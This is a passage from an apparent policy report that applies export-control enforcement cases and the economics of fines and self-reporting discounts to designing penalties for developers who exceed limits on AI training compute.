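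US officials have reported increases in serious disclosures. Gibson Dunn reports that BIS received nearly 80% more potentially serious disclosures in fiscal 2023 than in fiscal 2022, while the total number stayed roughly constant. *Commerce Implements Regulatory Changes to Voluntary Self-Disclosure Process and Penalty Guidelines* (BIS, 2024) gives an increase of nearly 30% in significant disclosures in the 12 months after BIS announced its new policies, compared with the 12 months before. The two figures cover different periods and perhaps use different definitions of a serious case. Companies may have disclosed serious violations more often because silence had become riskier, but they may also have labelled more of their disclosures as serious, or committed serious violations more often.

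### What universities disclosed

BIS's *Trends in Voluntary Self-Disclosures Related to Academia* (2024) describes ten years of disclosures by US universities, which resemble AI laboratories more closely than arms manufacturers do.

| What the university disclosed | Number of disclosures |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized export of chemicals, microorganisms or toxins | At least 12 |
| Export to an organisation on the Entity List | At least 9 |
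| Release of controlled technology to foreign staff or students | At least 9 |
| Missing or undervalued export filings | 6 |
| Missing or inaccurate records | 3 |
| Misuse of the exception for temporary exports | 2 |

The Entity List names foreign organisations to which exports generally need a licence. Some universities checked a buyer against the list when the order arrived but not again before shipping, so they missed names the government had added in between. In the biological cases, researchers were often confused about how to classify small samples. The exception for temporary exports is the closest to a general authorization. It allows certain items to leave the country without a licence for up to a year, but some universities kept items abroad longer without applying for an extension. Their exports were lawful at first and became unlawful only because time passed, much as a training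 run can start within its class and later exceed the limits.

These disclosures total about 41, or four a year across all US universities. So many laboratories send samples abroad and employ foreign researchers that the true number of violations is almost certainly much higher.

### What companies paid

Bosch, the German engineering company, disclosed one of the clearest cases of misclassification. Two of its subsidiaries sold sensors and related software to the Chinese company Huawei and its affiliates, which were on the Entity List. The products were made entirely outside the United States, but US controls cover some foreign goods made with equipment derived from US technology. Bosch's compliance staff misunderstood this rule for four years. The company's US export-control team had only two people, and Bosch staff overlooked inquiries from other companies that had noticed the problem. One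 inquiry mentioned the record $300 million penalty that the hard-drive maker Seagate had paid in 2023 for breaking a rule of the same type.

BIS (2026) valued the sales at about $72.4 million and set the penalty at $36 million, close to the ceiling for a disclosed, non-egregious case. The Justice Department declined to prosecute, the first such decision by its national security division under the new policy. As a condition, Bosch gave up its pre-tax profit of about $11.4 million, part of which counts towards the $36 million. It also added 66 people to its trade compliance staff.

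Applied Materials, a US maker of chip-making equipment, partly built machines in the United States, finished them in South Korea and shipped them to SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker on the Entity List. Its trade staff had concluded that the work in Korea "substantially transformed" the machines and made them foreign. Edwards (2026) explains in *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* that this test comes from customs law and does not appear in the export regulations. The company paid about $252 million, which was twice the value of the transactions and the legal maximum.

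According to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials over Alleged Unauthorized Reexports* (2026), the bureau cited evidence of active evasion after it sent Applied Materials a letter about the controls in 2020. That made the mistake look much less innocent than Bosch's. The account mentions no voluntary disclosure, and the maximum penalty suggests the company received no credit for one.

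The following table adds three other companies that disclosed violations to the bureau.

| Company | Settlement | Disclosed? | Value of transactions | Penalty | Penalty as share of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalFoundries | October 2024 | Yes | $17.1 million | $0.5 million | 3% |
| Integra Technologies | December 2024 | Yes | $6.67 million | $3.3 million | 49% |
| Exyte | January 2026 | Yes | $2.85 million | $1.5 million | 53% |
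| Bosch | June 2026 | Yes | $72.4 million | $36 million | 50% |
| Applied Materials | February 2026 | No credit apparent | $126 million | $252.5 million | 200% |

GlobalFoundries, a chipmaker, sent 74 shipments of semiconductor wafers to a Chinese company on the Entity List. Integra's transistors and related products went to Russian users. The Chinese subsidiary of Exyte, a German engineering company, arranged for local suppliers to deliver US-controlled items to SMIC's plant in Beijing. Exyte knew who the customer was but did not realise that deliveries within China needed a US licence. Its penalty was slightly more than half the transaction value, so either the bureau considered the case egregious or other factors raised the amount. The statutory maximum was more than $5 million.

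Teledyne FLIR, a maker of thermal cameras, made an error closer to miscounting training compute. US controls can apply to a foreign-made product if enough of its value comes from controlled US parts. According to Edwards, Teledyne had undervalued those parts in calculations going back to at least 2013, and wrongly concluded that some of its cameras were below the threshold. In February 2026 it paid $1 million to settle this and two other kinds of violation, including missing records that a licence required it to keep.

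A company can accumulate hundreds of violations before it reports them. In one of the State Department's largest cases, the defence company RTX disclosed 750 and agreed in August 2024 to a $200 million penalty. Export Compliance Daily's *RTX to Pay Record $200M to Settle Alleged Defense Export Control Violations* attributes the violations to classification problems, employees who carried defence items abroad by hand, and breaches of licence terms. Most came from long-standing failures at an aerospace business that RTX had acquired, so RTX had inherited many of the wrong classifications. The exports reached China, Russia, Iran and Lebanon.

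BAE Systems' US subsidiary agreed in August 2026 to pay $36 million for 104 export violations, including 38 unauthorized exports of technical data to China (Lester, *BAE Systems' US subsidiary agrees $36 million ITAR settlement*, 2026). *$36 million penalty for export violations* (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, 2026) reports that the company had disclosed all but one of them. The State Department suspended half of the penalty on condition that the company spend that half on compliance. It also decided not to bar the company from exporting military technology, citing its disclosures, cooperation and improvements. For a defence company, keeping that access may be worth far more than a smaller fine.

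RTX's penalty averaged about $267,000 per violation and BAE's about $346,000, compared with a maximum of roughly $1.2 million per violation. The violations varied in seriousness, and officials have some choice in how many to charge, so RTX's lower average doesn't necessarily mean it was treated more leniently.

### Why these cases cannot measure the value of disclosure

Bosch and Applied Materials both misunderstood how far US controls reached, but Applied Materials paid four times as much relative to the value of its sales. Disclosure seems to explain only part of that difference. Under the penalty table, disclosure halves the penalty on a large sale, and egregiousness doubles it. The two companies' penalties fit that pattern, although officials could have reached the same amounts in other ways. Bosch also earned credit for its cooperation, which usually comes with disclosure but is a separate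 factor in the guidelines.

Companies also choose which violations to disclose. They are probably more willing to report an honest mistake than a deliberate violation, which officials would punish more severely anyway. For example, companies might disclose 100 violations, 10 of them serious, while officials find another 20, 10 of them also serious. If officials fine companies $1 million for each serious violation and nothing for the rest, the average fine is $100,000 for a disclosed violation and $500,000 for one that officials found. Disclosure seems to reduce the fine by 80%, even though officials give no credit for it.

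Published settlements can also understate the benefit of disclosure, because they include only the cases that ended in a penalty. If officials now forgave five of the 10 serious violations that companies disclosed, the public would see five disclosed cases and 10 undisclosed ones, each with a $1 million fine. A reader could conclude that disclosure earned nothing, although it had halved the expected fine for a serious violation. The companies in the table above are among the minority that disclosed violations and still paid a penalty.

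Neither comparison includes violations that nobody discovered. A company that stays silent may pay nothing, so it has to weigh the discount against its chance of escaping detection. The next section covers this calculation.

The official explanation of a single penalty is better evidence, because it compares the amounts before and after the discount on the same facts. Rosenbaum and colleagues report that the bureau reduced its penalty calculation for Bosch by 50%. That figure is only as reliable as the starting amount, which officials chose and could have set high to make the discount look generous.

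### Fines for companies that disclosed

Lawyers for exporters object that disclosure can still be very expensive. Troutman points out that Exyte reported itself, that its goods were all in the least restricted category, and that some of them had reached SMIC through other companies' distributors. Exyte still paid more than half the value of the goods. The firm warns that if officials punish such companies more severely, others will fix their problems internally without disclosing them. TE Connectivity paid $5.8 million after disclosing exports of what BIS called "low-level items" to parties linked to Chinese military electronics programmes. In a State Department case, a company that had filed 24 disclosures over nearly five years paid $51 million, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *$51 million fine, compliance measures imposed for export violations*.

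The usual reply is that these cases are exceptional and would have ended worse without disclosure. Exyte could have paid more than three times as much. The bureau's fines for companies that disclosed have mostly concerned China, Russia or semiconductors, where officials see the greatest danger to national security. If disclosure cancelled every penalty, a company could also make a profitable sale without a licence and report it afterwards. David Peters, the head of export enforcement, told a congressional committee in February 2026 that even the current fines were too low to deter violations, The Free Press Journal reported.

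The reply is fairly convincing about the size of the fines but less so about their unpredictability. GlobalFoundries paid 3% of the value of its shipments and Integra paid 49%, within two months of each other and under the same guidelines. There may have been good reasons for the difference, but a company reading the guidelines in advance could not have calculated either amount. The regulation lets the bureau alone decide how much weight to give a disclosure, and the company has no legal right to a reduction. Policy can also change while a company is deciding whether to disclose. The bureau's civil penalties rose from $10 million in 2024 to $108 million in 2025.

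A company with a minor error faces much less uncertainty because it can expect a letter within about 60 days. The outcome is harder to predict for honest mistakes with serious consequences, and a misclassified training run could well be one. Regulators could reduce this uncertainty without promising leniency by publishing every outcome, including cases that end without a fine. British exporters can look up how many disclosures ended in a settlement offer, whereas US exporters, according to Troutman, have relied largely on reassurance from officials.

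## What penalties make honest self-assessment worthwhile

For a large sale, US export officials halve the base penalty if the company disclosed the violation. Whether that is enough to encourage disclosure depends on how likely officials were to find the violation anyway, because a company that expects to escape detection loses money by confessing, even at a steep discount. Economists have worked out how large the fine and the discount need to be, and the calculation is simplest for a deliberate violation.

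### Fines for a deliberate violation

Suppose a developer could gain $50 million by training a restricted model without a licence, perhaps by reaching customers a year before its rivals. Call the gain *G*, the detection probability *p*, and the fine for a violation that the regulator discovers *F*. The standard approach goes back to Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968. As Heyes (2000), in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, summarises it, a company treats fines like any other cost of doing business, so it obeys only if the expected fine is at least as large as the gain:

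*pF* ≥ *G*

When *p* is 0.2, the figure calculated earlier for random audits of a quarter of all runs, *F* must be at least $250 million. A $100 million fine would have an expected cost of only $20 million, leaving the developer $30 million ahead on average.

Audits cost money and fines cost little to impose, so by Becker's reasoning a regulator should audit rarely and fine heavily. In the earlier example of 200 runs a year, cutting audits from 50 to about 13 would lower *p* to 0.05. The fine would then have to be $1 billion, which many developers could not pay.

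### How large the discount must be

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) models a violator who can confess and pay a fine *D*. After a violation, the developer discloses if *D* is no more than the expected fine for staying silent, *pF*, so the discount for disclosure must be at least 1 − *p*. In the example, *D* can be at most $50 million, 80% less than the full fine.

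| Detection probability | Fine needed to deter a $50 million gain | Highest disclosed fine | Smallest discount that works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1 billion | $50 million | 95% |
| 20% | $250 million | $50 million | 80% |
| 50% | $100 million | $50 million | 50% |
| 80% | $62.5 million | $50 million | 20% |

The 50% discount on large American export sales therefore works only if officials would have found at least half of all violations. If officials treat deliberate silence as a reason to call a case egregious, disclosure cuts the maximum penalty from twice the transaction value to half of it, a 75% reduction, and is worthwhile once the chance of detection, *p*, reaches 25%. In practice most disclosures end with a letter and no fine, so the real discount is much larger for minor violations. But a company with a 20% chance of being caught for a serious violation would still do better to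 stay silent. Kaplow and Shavell thought this problem was common, because discounts were often modest even where the chance of punishment was well below one.

They give other reasons why companies stay silent. Some underestimate the fine or the chance of detection, and some don't know that they have broken a rule. Others know that their violation is unusually hard to find. A developer that trained its model on chips missing from every register might put *p* at 5%. Its expected fine would be $12.5 million, so it would not pay $50 million to confess. A regulator that sets one discount for everybody will mostly hear from developers whose violations it had a fair chance of finding. However, a company that dislikes risk may pay more than *pF* to be rid of the uncertainty.

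### When a discount encourages violations

Forgiving every disclosed violation would encourage violations, because a developer can plan its disclosure in advance. It will break the rule whenever *G* exceeds the smaller of *D* and *pF*. If *D* were $10 million in the example, the developer could train the model, report itself and keep $40 million without any risk. Setting *D* equal to *pF* makes the average penalty the same whether or not the developer confesses, so the option to confess does not make the violation more attractive.

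The disclosed fine must therefore be at least *G* and at most *pF*. If the full fine is $250 million, both limits are $50 million, so only a disclosed fine of exactly $50 million would work. If the full fine is $400 million, *pF* rises to $80 million and any disclosed fine from $50 million to $80 million would work. The regulator needs this margin because it will not know *G* exactly.

Stafford (2008), in *Self-Policing in a Targeted Enforcement Regime*, explains that the US Environmental Protection Agency can waive the whole punitive part of a fine when a company discloses a violation, but still collects whatever the company saved by breaking the rule. A factory that skipped its waste sampling for several months still owes the cost of the sampling, so it gains nothing by skipping it and disclosing the violation later. The agency also refuses the waiver if the same facility had a similar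 violation in the previous three years. An AI regulator could copy both conditions, although a developer's head start over its rivals is much harder to value in money than a missed sample.

The discount also needs to shrink as the regulator gets closer to finding the violation. Kaplow and Shavell argue that criminals should get a large reduction for confessing when the police have little evidence and a small one when the police have a lot. Suppose the regulator announces each audit in advance, auditors recognise 80% of the errors in the runs they examine, and a developer with a hidden violation has a 25% chance of receiving a notice. If the developer can still disclose for $50 million after receiving a notice, it will stay silent until then. Its expected cost falls to 0.25 × $50 million, or $12.5 million, which makes the violation profitable. If *D* rises to $200 million on the day of the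 notice, the expected cost returns to $50 million, and the developer will still disclose, because its expected fine in the audit would also be $200 million.

### What the regulator gains from disclosure

Fining developers *pF* when they disclose a violation leaves deterrence unchanged, but Kaplow and Shavell find that self-reporting lowers enforcement costs because officials need not audit anyone who has confessed. The saving is small where most people comply. If the developers of all 20 misclassified runs in the earlier example came forward, the regulator would audit a quarter of the remaining 180, which is 45 audits instead of 50. Heyes reports a related result from a 1993 model by Arun Malik, in which self-reporting leads officials to audit firms less often but punish them more often.

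Punishing more often also costs money, because officials have to process every disclosure, including those about violations they would never have found. Under Kaplow and Shavell's formula, with a 25% chance of audit, disclosure saves money overall only if processing a case costs less than a third as much as an audit. That is a good reason to use a short form for small errors, or not to ask developers to report the most trivial ones.

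For AI training, early correction is probably worth more than the saved audits. Innes (1999), in *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*, points out that firms that do not report clean up only when the authority catches them, whereas firms that report can always clean up. With *p* at 0.2, silence would leave 16 of the 20 misclassified models in use. Disclosure would let officials test all 20 and, where necessary, have the developer withdraw them before the weights spread. Later work by Innes, which Stafford summarises, adds that companies with less reason to hide spend less on hiding, but that a company that can limit the damage afterwards may take less care at the start.

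Disclosure could also lead the regulator to change how often it audits. *Self-reporting and Market Structure* (Rablen and Samuel, 2021) models an industry with a limited number of competitors and a regulator that weighs the cost of audits against the harm. If auditing a large firm costs the same as auditing a small one, self-reporting lowers compliance in a concentrated industry and raises it in a competitive one. If auditing a larger firm costs more, the pattern reverses. Frontier AI is a concentrated industry, and auditing a bigger developer presumably costs more, so self-reporting would raise compliance. In either case, a regulator can avoid a drop in compliance by keeping its audit rate unchanged and spending the savings on better audits.

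### Fines for honest mistakes

The condition *pF* ≥ *G* assumes a developer that weighs a gain against a fine, so it doesn't apply to one that miscounts its compute by mistake. Fines can still affect how carefully a developer counts. Suppose an outside review would cut the chance of misclassifying a run from 10% to 2%. If each error brings an expected fine of $50 million, the review saves the developer 8% of that on average, so it will pay up to $4 million for the review. If the expected fine is $5 million, it will pay only up to $400,000.

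The regulator could apply strict liability, which ignores how careful the developer was, or negligence, under which the developer pays only if it took less care than the rules require. Either could persuade the developer to buy a $3 million review. Under strict liability, the review would reduce expected fines by $4 million. Under a negligence rule that requires the review, buying it would eliminate an expected fine of $5 million.

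Strict liability and negligence differ in what happens after the review. Under strict liability, a careful developer still faces an expected fine of $1 million for the errors that slip through, so it has a reason to stay well below the compute limit, but also to apply for licences it doesn't need. Under negligence, it can reopen its old files without fear of a fine, which makes disclosure much easier, but someone has to decide how much care is enough. A general authorization could settle much of this in advance by listing the required checks, such as an itemised compute account and a second classification when the run reaches 80% of the limit. A developer that had completed the checks would owe nothing for an honest error it disclosed, while one that had skipped them could not easily pass off a deliberate violation as a mistake.

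If auditors wrongly fail 4.4% of honest runs, the highest rate in the tests of repeated training described earlier, and the regulator fines every one, an honest developer faces an expected fine of $2.75 million when *F* is $250 million. Obeying the rule then saves the developer less, so by Kaplow and Shavell's formula for errors, *F* would have to rise to about $265 million to deter the same $50 million gain. It would be better to investigate each failed audit before imposing a fine than to raise the fine for everybody.

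### Why a company may prefer not to look

In the 1990s the Coors Brewing Company paid for a costly environmental review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado, and discovered that spilled beer was producing illegal ethanol emissions. The state sought more than $1 million in fines based on the company's own disclosure, although officials would never have known of the emissions without the review. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, use this case to introduce a problem that simpler models leave out. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, violators know what they have done, but a company that has misread a technical rule must first spend money to find out. The review also creates documents and informs employees, which makes it easier for officials to discover any violations the company doesn't fix.

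Their model can be applied to a developer that suspects an old classification was wrong. Suppose that the regulator has a 15% chance of finding the error if the developer never reviews its files and a 30% chance if it does. The error will do $100 million of harm unless the developer withdraws its AI system, which would cost it $60 million. The review costs $5 million. Society gains $35 million if the developer reviews its files and then withdraws the system.

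To get a developer to correct an error it has found, the regulator might set the fine at $333 million, which makes the expected fine after a review equal to the harm. But a developer that never does a review is half as likely to be caught, so its expected fine is only $50 million. A review and a correction together cost $65 million, so the developer saves money by not looking. A negligence rule does not solve this problem. Correcting the error costs less than the harm, so leaving it in place would be negligent and the fines would be the same as under strict liability.

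Pfaff and Sanchirico propose setting the main fine for a company that does not assess itself, and a lower one for a company that does and discloses what it finds.

| What the developer does | Expected cost with one fine of $333 million | Expected cost with a fine of $667 million, or $100 million if disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Never reviews its files | $50 million | $100 million |
| Reviews and corrects | $65 million | $65 million |
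| Reviews, then discloses without correcting | – | $105 million |
| Reviews, then does nothing | $105 million | $205 million |

In the right-hand column, reviewing and correcting is the cheapest choice. In the model, a company that corrects the problem owes no fine. A training run differs from a leaking tank in this respect, because withdrawing the AI model does not undo the unlawful run. To get the same result, a regulator would have to promise that a developer that finds, reports and corrects an honest error will pay little or nothing.

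Many enforcement policies punish violations more heavily when the company knew about them. US export officials, for example, treat awareness of a violation as an aggravating factor. This makes sense when managers knew of an unlawful export and let it continue, but less sense for an old classification that nobody has rechecked. Pfaff and Sanchirico propose an extra fine for violations that the company would have corrected had it known about them, and call this inverse negligence. When auditors find an error that would have been cheap to fix, they can infer that the developer never checked.

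They also suggest lower fines when officials find a violation through the company's own internal review. In their example, a revealing document leads officials to 70% of the violations they find at companies with a review, compared with 20% at companies without one. Expected fines are equal for the two kinds of company if officials charge one and a third times the harm when there was such a document and eight times the harm otherwise. (The article prints "one-third" for the first figure, but the expected fines are equal only at one and a third.) No regulator could calculate such figures for AI training today, but a plain promise not to use a developer's compliance reviews to increase its fine would have a similar effect.

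Disclosure is an imperfect sign of honest effort. Pfaff and Sanchirico warn that a company might report its moderate violations to draw attention away from a serious one. Some companies will also reasonably decide that searching for violations is not worth the cost, so the regulator must keep auditing those that report nothing.

### Concentrating on past violators

If the law caps fines at a low level, a regulator can try to make them a stronger deterrent by watching past violators more closely. *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (Friesen, 2001) sets out and extends a model of this approach that the environmental economist Winston Harrington proposed in 1988. The regulator divides companies into an ordinary group and a watched group, which faces more frequent inspections and higher fines. A violation moves a company into the watched group, and it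 can leave only by passing an inspection.

Suppose a developer could gain $50 million a year by breaking the rule and the law caps the fine at $40 million. The fine alone would not deter it, even if detection were certain. Now suppose the regulator inspects developers in the ordinary group with a probability of 20% and doesn't fine them, but inspects those in the watched group with a probability of 50% and imposes the full fine for violations. By Friesen's formula, a watched developer that values next year's money at 90% of this year's will obey the rule to get back to the ordinary group, as long as the gain from breaking it is less than about $52 million.

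But the same developer spends about 71% of its time in the ordinary group, where it breaks the rule every year. Friesen shows that targeting has no advantage if the regulator wants full compliance, because a developer that always obeys has nothing to fear from the watched group. Harrington's method suits pollution, where obeying more often reduces the total damage. It suits a pause on training less well, because one restricted model may be enough to do the harm.

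The evidence for the model is mixed. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested it in a laboratory and found that people's compliance changed less sharply between the groups than the model predicts. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, shows that the result may not hold when the regulator does not know what compliance costs each firm. Stafford adds self-disclosure to the model and finds that if disclosing an accidental violation costs little and gets a firm out of the watched group, some firms will disclose instead of obeying other rules. This happened over a fairly small range of costs in her calculations, and for other firms disclosure and compliance rose together.

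### The American cap on export fines

The condition *pF* ≥ *G* also shows which sales the American cap of twice the transaction value can deter. Let *V* be the value of a large sale and *m* the seller's margin, the share of the price that it keeps as profit. The gain is then *mV* and the maximum fine is 2*V*, so fines alone can deter the sale only if:

*p* ≥ *m* / 2

At a profit margin of 40%, officials must find at least a fifth of such violations to deter them. Bosch's pre-tax profit was about 16% of the value of the sales it disclosed. The maximum fine would deter sales like those if officials found 8% of them. If officials treated the case as an ordinary mistake and charged only the transaction value, they would have to find 16%.

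In *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, his testimony to a House subcommittee as head of export enforcement, Peters (2026) argued for higher fines by comparing the cap with the maximum of about $1.2 million per violation for military exports. The comparison supports his case only for small transactions, because twice the value of any sale above $600,000 already exceeds $1.2 million. His Applied Materials example is stronger, because officials could not have fined the company more, however serious they thought the case was.

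A bill in Congress would raise the maximum penalty to $1.2 million or four times the transaction value, according to the Office of Congressman Keith Self's *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 44–0 in April 2026, according to CongressDocket's *H.R. 5853* (2025). Senators John Kennedy and Andy Kim have introduced the same increase in the U.S. Senate's *ECRA Penalty Increase Act*. The condition would become *p* ≥ *m* / 4, so a 20% chance of detection would deter sellers with margins of up to 80%.

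A higher cap achieves much less if detection is rare. If officials find 1% of violations, the present maximum deters only sellers with margins below 2%, and doubling it would raise that threshold to 4%. Peters also told the subcommittee that his staff could not keep up with the volume and complexity of violations. More investigators would raise *p* directly. A longer time limit for bringing cases might also raise it, since investigations often use up most of the present five years. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026) records another vote of 44 to none, on the same day, for a ten-year limit.

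### A base for fines on training runs

A training run has no buyer and no price, so an AI regulator could not copy the American formula. The nearest substitute is the cost of the computing. The run in the earlier example of forgotten reinforcement learning used about 772,000 chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $3 an hour, the computing would cost $2.3 million, and a fine of twice that would be $4.6 million. This would not deter a developer that expected to gain $50 million by breaking the rule, even if it were certain to be caught.

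| Possible base for the fine | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the computing | Bills and chip records show it | May be a small fraction of the gain |
| Developer's gain from the model | Matches the theory | Hard to estimate, especially before release |
| Annual turnover of the whole company group | Appears in the accounts | Very low for a new company |
| Fixed sum for each unit of compute above the limit | Predictable, and rises with the violation | Somebody has to choose the sum |

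The maximum penalty should probably be the highest of several amounts, as in American export law. A percentage of annual turnover could reach the necessary level for the largest developers, since a fine of $250 million would be 2.5% of turnover for a company group with a turnover of $10 billion. A multiple of the computing cost would set a minimum for developers with no revenue yet.

Whatever the fine is based on, it should rise with the size of the violation. Heyes explains that once a firm has decided to break a limit, how far it goes depends on the extra fine for going further, not on the overall level of the fine. If every run above 10^24 FLOP brought the same fine, a developer that meant to cross the line would have no reason to stop at 2 × 10^24 rather than continue to 10^25.

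### Developers that cannot or need not pay

A company cannot pay a fine larger than its assets. If a startup has $60 million in assets and the detection probability is 0.2, its expected fine is at most $12 million. The regulator would have to detect 83% of violations to deter a gain of $50 million. Limited assets also weaken the discount for confessing, because the startup will not pay more than $12 million to confess, however large the legal fine is. Large companies can put themselves in the same position. Heyes cites evidence that American corporations moved environmentally risky work into subsidiaries with few assets to protect the parent company. An AI law could prevent this by making the parent liable, or by requiring a deposit or insurance before a company may use the authorization.

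Fines may have little effect on a developer with state backing. If a government pays its own laboratory's fine, the money returns to the same treasury, and the laboratory's managers may lose nothing. A foreign government might also compensate a developer for a fine if it wanted the model badly enough. In either case, the regulator would depend on measures that delay or prevent the work.

Very large fines have drawbacks even when companies can pay them. Heyes describes models in which firms facing higher fines spend more on lawyers, or on making their operations harder to inspect. If a regulator doubles *F* from $250 million to $500 million and the developer conceals enough to halve *p*, the expected fine does not change. Heyes concludes that where firms can easily hide things, inspections should be fewer and more thorough.

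### Sanctions other than fines

An AI regulator could take away a developer's right to use the general authorization, so that the developer would need an individual licence for every run. If a developer carries out ten permitted runs a year and each application costs $3 million in fees and delay, a two-year suspension costs $60 million. The developer cannot avoid this penalty by moving its assets, and a heavy user of the authorization loses more than an occasional one. The threat would do little to deter a company planning a single valuable run.

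The regulator should normally reserve suspension for undisclosed violations. Suppose that the full fine is $250 million, the disclosed fine is $30 million, and every violator also loses an authorization worth $60 million. A developer that confesses pays $90 million, while one that stays silent faces a 20% chance of losing $310 million, an expected cost of $62 million, so it has no reason to confess. If developers that disclose keep the authorization, confessing costs only $30 million and becomes the better choice. But *D* is then below the $50 million gain, so a deliberate violation would be profitable. The regulator could offer the $30 million terms for honest mistakes only and charge anyone who confesses to a deliberate violation between $50 million and $62 million.

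Requiring a developer to delete the weights of a disclosed model works like the EPA's rule on savings, because the developer cannot profit by training the model unlawfully and then confessing. But deletion also makes disclosure expensive for an honest developer. If the model is worth $50 million and deletion follows in every case, staying silent has an expected cost of $60 million (20% of $300 million), so disclosure costs less only if the fine for it is under $10 million. The regulator could strengthen the incentive to disclose by testing the model and granting a late licence if it would have approved the training run. Deletion is also hard to enforce, because officials cannot confirm that no copy survives, and it achieves nothing once the developer has published the weights.

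Personal penalties reach the people who make the decisions. Segerson and Tietenberg (1992), in *The Structure of Penalties in Environmental Enforcement*, noted that American authorities were increasingly penalising employees and officers as well as companies. Heyes's economic argument for personal penalties is that a fine on shareholders helps only if they can influence what employees do. Harrington (2010), *Comment on Antitrust Sanctions*, reports that Douglas Ginsburg and Joshua Wright argue that authorities cannot raise corporate fines far enough to deter price-fixing and should make more use of individual penalties, especially bans on holding office. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, threatening prison only for those who conceal a violation makes disclosure more attractive, and in theory nobody ever has to serve a sentence.

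Some evidence suggests that fines deter violations better than milder measures do. Shimshack and Ward (2005) studied the enforcement of American water-pollution rules and found that one additional fine reduced statewide violations by about two-thirds in the following year, while non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect. Suspending an authorization or prosecuting a manager is a much stronger threat than a letter or telephone call, so the finding does not rule out these measures, but it suggests that they should accompany fines.

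Personal liability can also prevent the disclosures a regulator wants. If the senior manager who must authorise a disclosure could go to prison for the violation, that manager has a strong reason to refuse, even if disclosing could save the company $200 million. The law could protect individuals who disclose promptly and reserve personal penalties for those who falsify a classification or conceal an error after learning of it. A company could also let directors who had no part in the training run decide whether to disclose.

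## Whether self-reporting programmes raise compliance

Regulators outside export control have offered leniency for self-reported violations for decades, and researchers have measured some of the results. American companies that disclosed environmental violations seem to have complied better afterwards, but few companies took part and most of them disclosed paperwork errors. Leniency for price-fixing has exposed much more serious offences. In tax, people report most accurately when the tax authority already has the figures from someone else.

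### What companies disclosed to the EPA

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) introduced the waiver of punitive fines, described earlier, in its Audit Policy of December 1995. To earn the full waiver, a company must disclose a violation within 21 days of discovering it (10 days before 2000) and normally correct it within 60 days. A company that found the violation without an internal audit or a similar systematic check gets only a 75% reduction. A company gets no reduction if the agency has already announced an inspection or if the violation caused serious harm.

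The agency regularly cited the number of disclosures as evidence of success. By October 1999, about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues (2002) coded the agency's files on disclosures from 1994 to 1999 and compared them with violations the agency had found through ordinary enforcement.

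| Type of violation | Disclosed under the Audit Policy | Found by ordinary enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and record-keeping | 91.5% | 17.0% |
| Other, including emissions | 8.5% | 83.0% |

A single company could inflate the number of disclosed violations. An EPA newsletter of March 1998 described 600 violations, of which 511 came from GTE, a telephone company that had not told state agencies and fire departments about batteries containing sulphuric acid at 229 of its sites.

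A reporting violation can still be serious, since firefighters need to know what is inside a burning building. Pfaff and colleagues therefore compared the fines the agency proposed before any discount, and found further evidence that the disclosed violations were less serious.

Part of the difference probably comes from the policy's terms. The waiver does not cover what a company saved by not complying, so a company that put off buying expensive pollution equipment gains much less from disclosure than one that forgot a form. Inspectors may also look harder for emissions than for missing paperwork, in which case the violations they find would be more serious on average than those they miss.

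*Corporate self policing and the environment* reached a similar result with a different sample. It compared all 551 companies that used the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 that did not use it but were caught breaking an environmental law in the same period. Companies tended to use the policy to disclose violations of reporting requirements rather than more serious emissions or permit violations, and large companies were more likely to use it than small ones.

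### Protected reports in aviation

Aviation regulators want to hear about small errors, because an error that does no harm on one flight may cause a crash on another. On 1 December 1974 a TWA flight descended too early on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake about six weeks earlier and narrowly avoided a crash. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

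The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) created the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. NASA runs it, so the people who receive the reports cannot punish anyone, and they remove names before sharing what they learn. If the FAA discovers a reported violation in some other way, it will still find the pilot at fault but waive the penalty, provided the pilot filed the report within ten days and had no other violation in the past five years. The waiver does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents.

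Under the American export scheme, an exporter has to reach officials before they learn of the violation and open an inquiry, but a pilot can get this protection by filing a report even after a controller has noticed the error. Pilots therefore have a strong reason to report mistakes that somebody else probably saw.

The system has collected well over a million reports, and NASA uses them to warn airlines and airports about specific hazards. Its effect on accidents is much harder to establish. Flying became far safer over the same decades, but airlines also introduced collision-warning systems, better simulators and more reliable aircraft, and there was no airline industry without the reporting system to compare against. The number of reports is weak evidence, because it rises both when pilots make more errors and when they become more willing to admit them.

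Reports also achieve little unless somebody analyses them. In *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action Program* (2009), the US Department of Transportation's inspector general criticised the FAA for failing to use reports from a related scheme for airline employees to identify national trends.

### Leniency for cartels

A cartel is a secret agreement between competitors, usually to fix prices or divide up customers. Since August 1993 the US Justice Department has offered cartel members much more generous leniency than before, and the first to confess can escape prosecution entirely. The others generally cannot, so each member has to worry that another will confess first.

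*Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) tested whether leniency helped, using every cartel case the US Department of Justice brought over 20 years. Nobody can count the cartels that escape discovery, so Miller relied on how the number of discoveries changed over time. Suppose 100 cartels are active and the authorities find 10 in a year. If leniency raises the chance of discovery from 10% to 16%, they will find 16 in the first year. If leniency then deters companies from forming cartels and only 40 remain active, discoveries will drop to about six. A jump followed by a fall below the original level would suggest that leniency had improved both detection and deterrence.

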